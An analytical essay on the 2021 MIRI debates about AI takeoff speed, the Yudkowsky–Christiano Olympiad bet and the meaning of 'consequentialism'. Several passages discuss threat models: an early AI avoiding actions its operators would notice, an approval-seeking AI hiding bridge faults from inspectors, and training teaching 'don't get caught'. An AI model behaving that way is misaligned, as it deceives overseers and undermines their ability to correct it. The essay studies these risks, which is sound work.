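Yudkowsky doubted that useful AI would noticeably raise economic growth, because regulation and slow adoption hold back so much of the economy. He said that people could already design a vaccine in a day, so doing it in an hour would hardly help if approval still took years. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until the world ended. Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, robots, solar panels and semiconductors, and that at least one country would probably build them.

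Christiano's definition has a weakness, because whether the economy doubles in four years depends on how quickly people adopt AI as well as on how smoothly it improves. If governments kept capable systems off the market, the economic test could indicate a fast takeoff even though AI had improved gradually for years. Yudkowsky said that caring so much about economic output felt alien to him, and that talking about it probably hid a more important disagreement.

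AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was one of Yudkowsky's main examples of a sudden advance. Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated the jump, and in a later session with him and Cotra, he asked how it would compare with a graph of chess programs' progress over time. Christiano attributed the quick improvement in Go programs to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had previously set the standard. He did not expect this to happen with AGI, because by then companies would have invested trillions of dollars and made the easy improvements.

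Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from a neglected part of a large field. The world was spending heavily on ways to travel when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but not many people were researching powered flight. Similarly, AI as a whole could attract a trillion dollars while hardly anyone worked on the design that mattered.

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano applied their views to a new result. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought this, if true, might falsify Christiano's view outright. By one estimate, a version of EfficientZero's predecessor, MuZero, would have needed about four times as much data. Christiano was not very surprised, because he guessed that the field had improved by factors of about four and two in the preceding years, and few people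 were working on the problem.

In that conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky also identified what would count against gradualism. Christiano said that large jumps are typically surprising when many people are already making steady progress on a problem, and that many people will usually work on a problem worth a lot of money. Yudkowsky asked whether this view depended on AGI coming from the mainstream of AI research. Christiano agreed that it did, and said that anything close to transformative AI would have more people working on it than language models had in 2021. A big application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

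The assumption has held up so far, because the leading models of 2026 descend from the language models that were already attracting investment in 2021. Yudkowsky had also allowed that AGI might come from heavily funded research, though he thought this was less like the history of technology he knew, and he still expected everyone to die.

### Chimpanzees and the core of intelligence

Yudkowsky's most important example of a sudden advance was the human species. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10% of humans' impact on the environment, and that no other species went 10% of the way to the Moon.

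Christiano had answered this in 2018. Evolution did not select chimpanzees or humans for usefulness in the modern sense, so the difference in their usefulness is weak evidence about what happens when people deliberately pursue it. A process can make steady progress on what it selects for while other traits change abruptly. For example, a grower who selects apples only for size may find that one new variety keeps twice as long. A grower selecting for shelf life would probably have found several smaller improvements first. Developers want AI to be useful, so Christiano expected its usefulness to rise more smoothly.

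Yudkowsky agreed that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality. But he thought human evolution also shows what kinds of mind are possible. A chimpanzee has only genes that helped its ancestors live as chimpanzees or as earlier animals. Natural selection added not many more genes and produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear plants. He concluded that a small change in design can extend a mind's abilities to a great many subjects at once.

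The idea of a general core matters to the debate about takeoff. In one illustration, Yudkowsky listed abilities he said chimpanzees have: perception with some control over imagination, a store of concepts, memory of events and memory for skills. In his account, adding some reflection turns this combination into a human mind. If researchers found a comparable combination for AI, they could immediately run it on 100 times as many chips, which evolution could not do with a brain. Yudkowsky presented this as only one possible route.

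Christiano thought that if generality was so valuable, developers would look for it early and accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. The first general AI would then be weak in most other respects. Yudkowsky found this quite plausible, but said it didn't show that general AI would stay weak for several years. The first general AI might already have abilities that early humans lacked, such as writing code, and its developers could quickly give it much more computing power.

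They also measured the speed of human progress differently. Yudkowsky observed that in about 10,000 years, a very short time for evolution, people had gone from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to barely being able to build AI. Christiano replied that cultural change overtook biological evolution when it became equally fast, not when it became almost infinitely fast. He expected AI to overtake human researchers in the same way, when both were making progress at similar rates.

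Rob Bensinger raised a different difficulty in a later session with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He was confused about what the low impact of most innovations had to do with whether there is an algorithm within reach that can do human-level scientific reasoning without enormous computing power, which he saw as a fact about the physical world. Past innovations can't settle whether the algorithm exists, but they can be evidence about how well its first version would work, since new methods often need years of improvement before they beat the old ones.

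The chimpanzee argument therefore shows that a small change in a mind can eventually have enormous effects, but it does not show how many useful intermediate systems developers would build on the way. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano merely pointed out a difference between evolution and engineering, then returned to smooth progress as the default. That is a fair objection to using the difference as proof. But Yudkowsky also needed to show why the difference would not matter much, and a single evolutionary example is not enough to do that.

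Ngo later asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view. They also discussed the closely related view of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky said GPT-3 was some evidence for Amodei's view because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. But Yudkowsky doubted that enlarging GPT-3 would be enough to match people.

### The search for a bet

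Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's claim that events kept catching people with gradualist views "flat-footed". He said that anyone who wants credit for this has to predict something beforehand, and offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky struggled to find a suitable question. He thought they would both forecast the next few years by extending existing trends, since he expected business as usual until a sharp end and Christiano expected smooth growth all the way through.

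Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the future income of OpenAI's Codex. Christiano thought it might quickly reach some starting level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky did not think he could justifiably be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. He said he might be willing to bet on anything except Christiano's smooth curve. But stagnation would not have surprised Christiano either, so only an unusually large jump would have separated their forecasts.

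They also considered betting on economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in one year before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve, but he could win the bet only when the world was about to end. He also suggested that spending $10 trillion to train one AI model was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano did not expect such spending until after people had faced the alignment problem, so they did not bet on it.

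They could not learn much from a single question, because Yudkowsky's forecasts were broad. Christiano suggested finding five possible surprises that Yudkowsky considered 20% likely each and Christiano considered 5% likely. If the events were independent, the chance that none would happen was about 33% (0.8⁵) on Yudkowsky's figures and about 77% (0.95⁵) on Christiano's. If none happened, the result would favour Christiano by about 2.4 to 1. They never assembled such a set, but they did find one question of roughly this kind.

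### The Olympiad bet

MIRI (2021) published the September debate on 22 November, and Yudkowsky and Christiano resumed their search for something to bet on in the comments. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI began to solve prominent theorem-proving problems in 2023 and won the IMO Grand Challenge in 2024. The challenge was to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems. Christiano initially put the chance of a win in 2024 at about 1%, then gave less than 4% for a win by the end of 2025.

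A reader mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky answered that his own estimate was at least 16%. Christiano then examined ten years of past papers and found that contestants could sometimes win gold by solving only four problems. An AI would also have several attempts and might get an easy year. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept his estimate for an AI that could solve the hardest problem at 4%.

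Christiano recorded the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* early in 2022, after OpenAI had reported progress on formal mathematics. By his account, he thought there was less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 under the challenge's time limits, while Yudkowsky thought there was more than a 16% chance. They dropped the challenge's requirement that developers publish the AI's code. Christiano later treated the figures as exactly 8% and 16%, since Yudkowsky had not raised his.

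They bet credit as forecasters instead of money. A gold medal would give Yudkowsky

log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit,

because he had considered it twice as likely. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. One bit would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's for somebody who had trusted them equally. But Christiano withdrew his suggestion that readers should actually do this, because neither man had thought carefully about the subject. A bet between people who have each spent a few hours on a question is a weak test of their theories of intelligence.

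In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both reported gold-medal performances at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the company's experimental language model had two sessions of four and a half hours, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Each company's system solved the first five of the six problems.

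The deadline was somewhat ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano required an AI built before that year's contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano hoped they would use his definition, which was more precise. One reader of the bet thought at first that OpenAI's announcement did not quite meet its standards. Another later reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky does not appear to have published a score of his own, but he won under the recorded terms.

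### What the medal was evidence for

Christiano had said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second change multiplies the odds by about 2.3, slightly more than the doubling implied by the one bit of evidence he had assigned to the bet. He thought an early gold medal would suggest that progress depends more on when somebody makes a serious engineering effort and less on the slow, smooth scaling of AI models.

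The result favored Yudkowsky on timing, although he too had considered it unlikely. The progress leading up to it looks more like what Christiano had described. An OpenAI system had solved two Olympiad problems by early 2022, and AI reached silver-medal standard in July 2024 and gold a year later. In 2021 Christiano had said that AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He had also guessed that an AI that won gold would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems. The systems of 2025 reached gold sooner than he expected, but they did not jump straight past the best human contestants.

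The bet is weak evidence about takeoff in general. Christiano had warned that theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there would hardly test his claim that progress is gradual in crowded fields. He thought a sudden large advance in a valuable, crowded field would be a serious problem for his view.

The medal is even weaker evidence about whether capable systems pursue goals. Yudkowsky had already told Ngo that a superhuman theorem prover need not be agentic, so under his theory a system with goals was no more likely to win gold than one without. Christiano also said that the result would not bear much on "deep facts about intelligence", because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.

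The way OpenAI obtained its result is more informative about generality. A former Olympiad medallist had warned that specialized programs might win gold in a favourable year by using algebra to solve the geometry problems and dedicated solvers for certain equations. Wei said that OpenAI had not used a narrow, task-specific method. If so, the result is some evidence that training can produce broad reasoning ability. But that ability is not the same as a tendency to pursue aims outside the exam. Researchers could test for that tendency by giving the system a way to cheat and seeing whether it used it.

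### Help from weaker systems

In his June 2022 reply, Christiano connected gradual progress to AI safety. He expected AI to help with alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous, first by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment work. He therefore thought it was misguided to search for a single pivotal act, since many smaller contributions could reduce the danger.

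He also questioned Yudkowsky's use of evolution to predict what training would produce. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can choose what to reward and change the training when they dislike the results. If breeders selected people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he would expect them to get those traits, at least within the range of ordinary human behaviour, but he was less sure what would happen far outside that range. This dispute concerns how well training can shape an AI's motives, not what "optimization" means.

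Yudkowsky had already given reasons to doubt that weaker systems would help much. He told Ngo that an AI doing alignment research would itself need a lot of alignment. In his comments on *Takeoff Speeds*, he imagined an early AI that partly understood its situation and avoided actions its operators would notice and dislike. He expected the operators to take this as a sign of good behaviour. He thought that if they recognized the danger and stopped, somebody else would go ahead.

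This is a serious worry for Christiano's position because he accepted, in his list of agreements, that dangerous AI might arrive without a strong consensus that it was dangerous, and that even a consensus might lead to a totally unproductive response.

Speeding up alignment research is also not enough by itself. Suppose that, at the current pace, researchers need ten years to learn how to align a dangerous AI and developers need six years to build one. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment will take five years and development will take three, so the dangerous AI will still arrive first. Weaker AI would have to help alignment research considerably more than it helped development, or persuade people to slow development.

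## Attempts to agree on terms, during the conversations and after

Ngo and Yudkowsky noticed on the first day that their terms were causing problems. Ngo called his own term "agentic" underspecified, and Yudkowsky said people had become confused by the terms he usually used. After each of the first two sessions, Ngo wrote a summary of both positions, and Yudkowsky corrected the summary of his own position line by line, as the log of their conversations shows. Many of his corrections concern small words such as "the" and "will", but several changed what the summary claimed.

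### Corrections to Ngo's summaries

| Ngo's draft of Yudkowsky's view | Yudkowsky's correction | Change in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment techniques "will not be good enough" | They will be very far from adequate "on our current trajectory" | The forecast now depends on what people do |
| "The core concept" people have trouble grasping is consequentialism | "A" concept | Consequentialism is one sticking point among many |
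| The search process "is so general" | It is so general "by default" | Somebody might build a narrower one with extra work |
| "It'll be very hard to" constrain the search | "I don't currently see how to" | A claim about the problem becomes a report of what Yudkowsky knows |
| Solving intellectual problems has a deep connection with taking over the world | So does chipping flint handaxes, if one learns it in a very general way | The danger comes from general learning, whatever the subject |

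Ngo needed two attempts at the first correction. He changed "will not be good enough" to "will be very far from adequate", and Yudkowsky objected that this still predicted failure whatever people did. A doctor who says that a patient will die without treatment isn't wrong if the patient is treated and recovers, whereas a doctor who simply says that the patient will die is. Yudkowsky was hardly more hopeful after the correction, since he thought people were "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving" on their present course. But his forecast became harder to judge, because if AI turns out well, somebody will have to decide whether people changed course or he was mistaken about the course they were on.

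Replacing "it'll be very hard to" matters more for Yudkowsky's argument, because saying that he can't see how to do something leaves open that someone else can. To forecast catastrophe on that basis, he also needed to claim that nobody else would find a method in time. He believed this because he thought new proposals in the field came from the same habit of overlooking the original difficulty. Ngo could dispute that judgement about other researchers without saying anything about consequentialism.

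Yudkowsky was puzzled that when he said a sentence about something, Ngo so often presented it as his "Key Thing". He suggested two unflattering reasons why people might do this: it makes MIRI look like a group of eccentrics obsessed with an odd concept, and it lets critics treat the disagreement as one about how important the concept is, without asking whether they have missed a smaller point. Ngo had emphasized the outcome pump because Yudkowsky had said that a time-travel story was a turning point in his own understanding, and consequentialism because it kept coming up. Ngo asked what role consequentialism played if it was not central, but the document contains no reply.

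Yudkowsky's own live remarks did not always meet the standard he set for Ngo. In their 14 September conversation, he said he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies sold self-driving cars. Two months later he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would very tentatively guess that". In the same conversation he said he could not confidently rule out a long period in which AI greatly raised economic output. He later decided that this understated his confidence that there would be no such period.

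The summaries also checked understanding in only one direction. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky to summarize Ngo's position, Yudkowsky doubted he could do so without making it a straw man. On 14 September Soares suggested that each man paraphrase the other until the other was satisfied. Yudkowsky said he would have more trouble than usual, because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out. Ngo had already said he was not advocating helplessness. They dropped the exercise and changed the subject, so nobody established whether Yudkowsky could state Ngo's view in terms Ngo accepted.

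### What Soares's label did

In his notes of 12 September, Soares used "Eliezer!consequentialism" for the property a plan has when it steers events to a particular outcome. Like Chalmers's subscripts, the label marks one sense of a word, so Ngo could agree that a plan had this property and still reserve "consequentialism" for minds that pursue goals.

Soares also argued that any plan good enough to work will be consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense. He imagined forcing a large language model to produce a detailed plan for saving the world. He expected the plan to ignore circumstances, call for impossible actions and include steps that worked against each other. A plan succeeds, he argued, to the extent that it lacks such faults, and lacking them is what Yudkowsky meant by being consequentialist. He compared this to a mental picture of a maze. Someone may guess at some walls and leave out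 others, but the picture is accurate only to the extent that observations of real walls shaped it.

He remarked that the claim about the maze was supposed to feel "fairly tautological", and the claim about plans is similar. If "consequentialist" means having whatever makes a plan fit together and reach its target, then successful plans are consequentialist by definition. Like his first point, this does not settle which AI systems will produce such plans. Soares recognized this and asked Ngo for a paraphrase rather than agreement.

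Soares also drafted a statement for Ngo to accept or amend, though he doubted that Ngo would endorse the exact wording. According to the draft, Ngo put nearly all his effort into aligning systems that memorize shallow patterns, because he expected this to be mostly sufficient. Soares said he put almost none of his own effort there, because he expected such systems neither to kill people nor to save them. Both statements are about what researchers should work on, so people could disagree with them without first agreeing on what consequentialism is.

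### "Miracle"

On 14 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement looked larger than it was because they understood the word "miracle" differently. When Ngo raised the prospect of another surprising revolution in AI, Yudkowsky answered that he had already allowed for a "miracle" and that people should prepare for one. Ngo took the word to mean an event of negligible probability. Yudkowsky replied that such events "are not much use in plans".

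Ngo could not remember Yudkowsky telling anyone to prepare for a miracle, so he searched the transcript. He found a passage from the previous session saying that people must keep their minds open to any miracle, because the future is often surprising. The word "miracle" had such strong connotations for Ngo that he hadn't read the passage as practical advice.

He then asked how likely it was that a miracle would save us. Yudkowsky did not think a number was very helpful, but said less than 10%. He added that much of his pessimism came from how unprepared people were to take advantage of a miracle. Suppose, for illustration, that a helpful surprise has a 40% chance of happening, and that people have a 20% chance of being ready to use it. The chance that it saves them is then 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, although the surprise itself would be nothing like a miracle in Ngo's sense.

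Ngo said he was now "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree", at least about AI cognition. Neither man had set out to apply the elimination test, but it had worked. Once they set aside the word "miracle", it was clear that both thought the future might bring a helpful surprise, though they still differed over what kind was likely. Yudkowsky suspected that Ngo was counting on the argument about consequentialism turning out to be wrong. Ngo called this partially correct and said he had a broad range of possibilities in mind.

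### Exercises instead of definitions

Yudkowsky did not expect better wording to solve the main problem. He thought people would have to learn to recognize consequentialism by working through examples rather than from a definition. He cited a story by the physicist Richard Feynman about students who had learned that light is polarized when it reflects from "a medium with an index". They did not realize that water is such a medium, so it did not occur to them that sunlight reflected from it would be polarized. Yudkowsky saw the same failure in people who could repeat his definition but thought that an AI that only wrote down plans was an exception.

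He had needed several examples himself. Thinking about human intelligence and evolution had not given him a general notion of optimization. He got one while writing an unpublished story about time travel, in which events had to lead somebody to go back in time and cause those same events. The people who built the time machine died in the story, because otherwise they would have prevented the journey. The requirement that history be consistent selected this outcome, without anyone in the story planning it.

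However, Yudkowsky did not know which exercises to give other people. The ones he had in mind use expected utility, and he said that listeners usually respond by proposing an agent that doesn't calculate any utilities. He compared these listeners to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each explanation of why a design fails with a more complicated design, until the error is too hard to explain.

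Yudkowsky may well be right that exercises are necessary. Medical students learn to read X-rays by looking at hundreds of images with somebody who can already read them, rather than from a definition of a tumour, and at first they miss things that are obvious to their teacher. But a hospital can check what they have learned, because biopsies later show which shadows were tumours. Yudkowsky had no comparable way to check what the exercises taught. If Ngo had finished them and still disagreed, Yudkowsky could have said that Ngo needed more, and Ngo could have answered that the exercises train people to see a pattern whether or not it is there.

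Ngo made a similar complaint in comments at the start of Shah and Yudkowsky. When Yudkowsky called something a prediction of consequentialism, Ngo said, he was in much the same position as if the investor George Soros had told him that it was a prediction of "reflexivity", Soros's theory of markets. Ngo agreed that having the whole idea explained to him would be the most reliable test, but he had asked for advance predictions as a substitute because the explanation was proving so difficult. He could ask for them and still accept that exercises might help.

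On 8 September, Ngo also offered to try Yudkowsky's way by pausing the argument to concentrate on learning, and he suggested that Yudkowsky trace how he had come to the belief. Soares proposed instead that they continue the debate and point out the problem whenever it arose. At the end of the 14 September session, Ngo thought he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views. He had not changed his mind much, but he thought this might be because he had not had time to absorb them.

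They did better when they defined a term by a task. Ngo asked what the hardest thing was that people could get an AI to do. Yudkowsky gave an example of a task he thought no AI could do without the world ending: designing a microscopic system that makes two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, and puts them on a plate. He used this as his definition of "powerful AI" when he did not want to start by arguing about pivotal acts. He said the important ability seemed to be inventing a whole field of engineering where nobody can easily run many fully detailed simulations.

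Ngo called this "a pretty reasonable bar", so he and Yudkowsky could now argue about the same system, though Ngo did not say that any AI able to meet the bar would be dangerous. Anyone with a microscope could also check whether an AI had met it by examining the strawberries.

### Shah's summary

In November, Shah wrote a summary of the debate for his newsletter and emailed it to Ngo and Yudkowsky for correction. He published the revised version in January (Shah 2022). Comparing the two versions shows how much the three could agree on by editing a text.

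The draft began with Yudkowsky's "main argument", and he objected to that phrase as he had with Ngo. Shah agreed to change it but still wanted to know what the argument was for. He suggested, among other possibilities, that it might be one of several independent arguments, so that losing it would make almost no difference, or that it might be Yudkowsky's main argument with emphases chosen to suit Ngo. The published version calls it "his argument in this dialogue", which is accurate but doesn't show how much depends on it.

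Shah also corrected the conclusion of his summary, which had said that people should expect a catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals towards which plans are aimed". Yudkowsky said that he did not think about the problem this way and did not want to rule out other kinds of solution, so Shah wrote instead that people should expect a catastrophe by default. Shah also asked whether to change an earlier sentence, which said that training does not constrain the goals of an AI's plans, but that sentence stayed in. The published summary of Yudkowsky's case therefore still relies on a description that he had said was not his own.

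The word "miracle" also led to a misunderstanding. In Shah's draft, Yudkowsky replied that a narrow AI might plausibly do useful alignment research, though this was unlikely. Yudkowsky said it was "just not plausible". Shah explained that he had taken "plausible" from Yudkowsky's remark about "the more plausible advance-specified miracles", and supposed Yudkowsky meant that it would still be a miracle. But that remark was about an AI that designs nanotechnology without ever learning about people, and Yudkowsky had told Ngo on the first day that he considered alignment research more dangerous. Shah revised the draft to say that any AI able to make a real difference to alignment research is almost certainly already dangerous.

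Ngo also objected to calling the systems he had in mind "narrow", because they included question-answering AIs with general intelligence. He pointed out that humans have general intelligence and cannot destroy the world. He rejected a sentence saying that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, since he thought plenty of people would use such systems for dangerous things. Shah removed the sentence and instead called the systems "not of world-destroying intelligence and agency". The new wording is closer to Ngo's view, but it describes the systems by the harm they can't do, so it doesn't help anyone recognize one in advance.

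The draft also said that a plan can be dangerous without an "agent" that specifically wanted the plan's goal. Yudkowsky found this confused, and said he would tell anyone stuck on the word "agent" to taboo it. Shah deleted the phrase, along with a sentence saying that it might be a small improvement if an AI only stated its plans. In September Yudkowsky had said that a planner for hypothetical situations might be noticeably less dangerous. He now said that having humans carry out the plans is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world. The two remarks are compatible, because the first is about how the planner works and the second is about how powerful its plans are, but both would be hard to fit into a one-line summary.

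### What remained after the wording was settled

In the opinion he added to the summary, Shah expressed "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will eventually build AI systems that produce such plans. Yudkowsky had spent two sessions trying to explain a similar view to Ngo. Shah was nevertheless more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and gave three reasons.

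Shah thought that measures such as having an AI only state its plans could raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes deadly, perhaps far enough for people to carry out a pivotal act first. He thought it "non-trivially probable" that the AI's goal would be good enough to avoid catastrophe without much alignment work. He also expected people to coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest actions. None of these points depends on the meaning of "consequentialist", so Shah's example is strong evidence that at least some of Yudkowsky's critics disagreed with him for reasons other than misunderstanding the term.

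The disagreement about goals is about whether alignment carries over to new situations as readily as ability does. In the notes he wrote for Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares said that training tends to give a system true beliefs and plans that work, but that coherence theorems do not determine what the plans will aim at. An AI that gets the strength of steel wrong will design bridges that fall down, whatever its goal is, so training can correct the mistake. But an AI that wants safe bridges and an AI that wants approval for its bridges may receive the same rewards throughout training. They will behave differently only when approval and safety require different designs, which may not happen until the AI can hide a fault from its inspectors.

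That is a good reason to expect ability to be the more robust of the two, but it does not show how often training will produce the wrong goal. Shah's "non-trivially probable" also covers a wide range of probabilities. If he meant 20% and Yudkowsky would have said 1%, they disagreed a great deal, but neither phrase gives a number.

When Yudkowsky and Shah began talking live on 6 November, Yudkowsky offered a theory of why abstract wording conceals such differences. He told another story about Feynman, who once asked a class discussing "essential objects" whether a brick was one, and found that everybody had a different idea of what that would mean. Yudkowsky thought that optimists about AI use equally loose descriptions. They picture "an AGI that just helps humans" supplying complete recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked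 how safe it would be.

Meanings can shift in this way, and naming one concrete system is a good remedy. This applies to pessimists too, since Yudkowsky had used "consequentialism" for DNA, cats and plans. He went further and told Shah that any consistent story about underlying mechanisms will be less optimistic than a forecast that freely combines desirable features. Shah replied that he did not understand why this would be true of every consistent story.

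Someone looking for a flat may imagine one that is cheap, large and central, then become less hopeful on finding that no flat is all three. This example supports Yudkowsky's rule when people have chosen the features because they want them. People can also combine frightening features that do not fit together, and checking those for consistency would make the forecast less gloomy. The rule is therefore sound advice for someone designing a safe AI, but not a general reason to expect disaster.

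### The open question session

MIRI ended the series with a public session in which readers questioned the participants. One reader quoted Ngo's verdict on his debate with Yudkowsky. Ngo did not find Yudkowsky's basic intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he did not think they were compelling enough to support so much of the argument. He thought that their different attitudes to high-level abstractions had limited the debate, and that the difference was hard even to pin down.

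Ngo therefore recommended that people stop debating Yudkowsky's worldview and try to "inhabit it deeply enough to rederive his conclusions". They might then find new ways to explain it that led to clearer points of disagreement. This concedes a lot to Yudkowsky, because it amounts to doing the exercises, but Ngo wanted the work to produce something an outsider could evaluate.

The session did not settle the vocabulary. One reader said that after some of the newer dialogues, he was less sure he knew what "corrigibility" was. Participants also began to disagree about "mainline", meaning the future someone mostly expects. One asked why Yudkowsky's critics so often described futures that were merely not absurd instead of their own mainline. Christiano answered that he considered a broad range of possible futures and usually gave probabilities. He did not think "mainline" was a good way to describe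 that, except in special cases.

Christiano was closer to Yudkowsky on alignment and ability than the rest of their argument might suggest. He thought that alignment methods that fail to scale up typically work until the AI can outsmart or overpower the people overseeing it. He did not expect many near misses in which an AI had absorbed part of what people value. He and Yudkowsky could therefore describe the same failure while disagreeing about how likely it was and how much warning people would get.

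### Blenders and Go programs

Scott Alexander returned to the subject in Alexander and Yudkowsky, a chat that MIRI published after the series. He asked why an AI that is punished for stealing should learn "don't get caught" when most children learn something closer to "don't steal". Yudkowsky answered that children evolved to respond to punishment this way. He compared it to an animal that grows thicker fur in cold weather. The cold only triggers the growth, and another species in the same cold would not grow the coat.

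Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. A five-year-old tries both "never steal" and "steal when you won't be caught", but he is so bad at judging when he will be caught that "never steal" works better, and the habit sticks. If so, an AI might pick up honest habits while it is still too weak to deceive people. Yudkowsky accepted that a child might learn never to press a certain button this way, but he thought psychology had shown that stealing and cheating are different. People are better at a logic puzzle when it involves catching cheats than when it involves letters and numbers, which suggests a built-in ability to spot cheats. That evidence is about human instincts, so it does not rule out Alexander's mechanism working in an AI.

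Talking did clear up one confusion. Alexander had asked whether engineers could give an AI the structure of a human brain and the experiences of a child, and get the same morality. Yudkowsky explained that human learning has two stages. Evolution first produced the instructions for wiring a brain, which he roughly estimated at about 7.5 megabytes, or 1% of the 750 megabytes in the genome. The brain then learns by different methods during life. Alexander realized that he had been treating evolution and childhood as one process, because an AI's training combines them, and said he would have to revisit his earlier thoughts. He had not been given any exercises, so explanation alone could sometimes work where Yudkowsky expected it to fail.

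Later in the chat, Yudkowsky explained what he meant by "consequentialism". Alexander asked how GPT-2, the language model that preceded GPT-3, could be less consequentialist than a person when it imitated text so consistently. Yudkowsky replied that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. He then imagined a blender that spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into wherever the apples were kept and blended them. If it did this in several houses, from different starting positions, he would say that it probably had some consequentialism in it, because it would otherwise be very unlikely to keep reaching the same result.

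This test is easy to apply, and it improves on the paraphrase about searching for high-scoring inputs, which had failed with Ngo. But Yudkowsky also considered how programs work internally, not just how they behave. He said that programs like AlphaGo are more consequentialist than people usually are, because searching through possible moves is such a large part of how they work. He also said that an enormously powerful computer playing Go by brute-force search would be "more purely consequentialist" than AlphaGo, even if it played only about as well.

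Ngo's definition would probably sort these examples the same way. An ordinary blender doesn't choose actions to reach a goal, GPT-2 does so little if at all, and AlphaGo does so only on a Go board. The two men were therefore closer on everyday cases than their arguments in September suggested. They still disagreed about systems, like Ngo's hypothetical planner, that produce an effective plan without trying to bring about the plan's result.

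### Later definitions

The participants later defined their terms more carefully, but separately. "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", which Ngo wrote with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann in 2022, defines a goal in terms of what happens inside a network. Roughly, a network has a goal if it represents certain outcomes internally and chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to them. This is a more exact version of what Ngo had called being a consequentialist. Machine-learning researchers can investigate it, but they can apply it with confidence only if they can tell what a network represents.

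In a 2023 post, Soares instead defined "wanting" by behaviour. By his definition, an AI wants a result if it keeps finding ways round whatever obstacles prevent it. He argued that long and difficult tasks are full of unexpected obstacles, so an AI that can complete them will tend to want things. People can test for this by putting obstacles in an AI's way.

Christiano replied that an AI might want something in Soares's sense only because someone had asked for it, and that people could then change what it wanted by giving it a different instruction. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on it having wants that people cannot control in this way. Soares's definition, which Christiano's objection does not challenge, leaves out this disputed property. An AI that works around every obstacle to booking a flight, but stops when its user cancels the trip, wants the booking by Soares's definition and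 does not threaten the user's control.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares still used "want" in the behavioural sense, as in a chess engine that "wants" to win. Ngo moved further from expected utility, and in 2025 he proposed a theory in which a mind is a coalition of smaller agents with their own goals, instead of a single maximizer. He and Yudkowsky seem never to have endorsed the same definition of consequentialism, wanting or having a goal.
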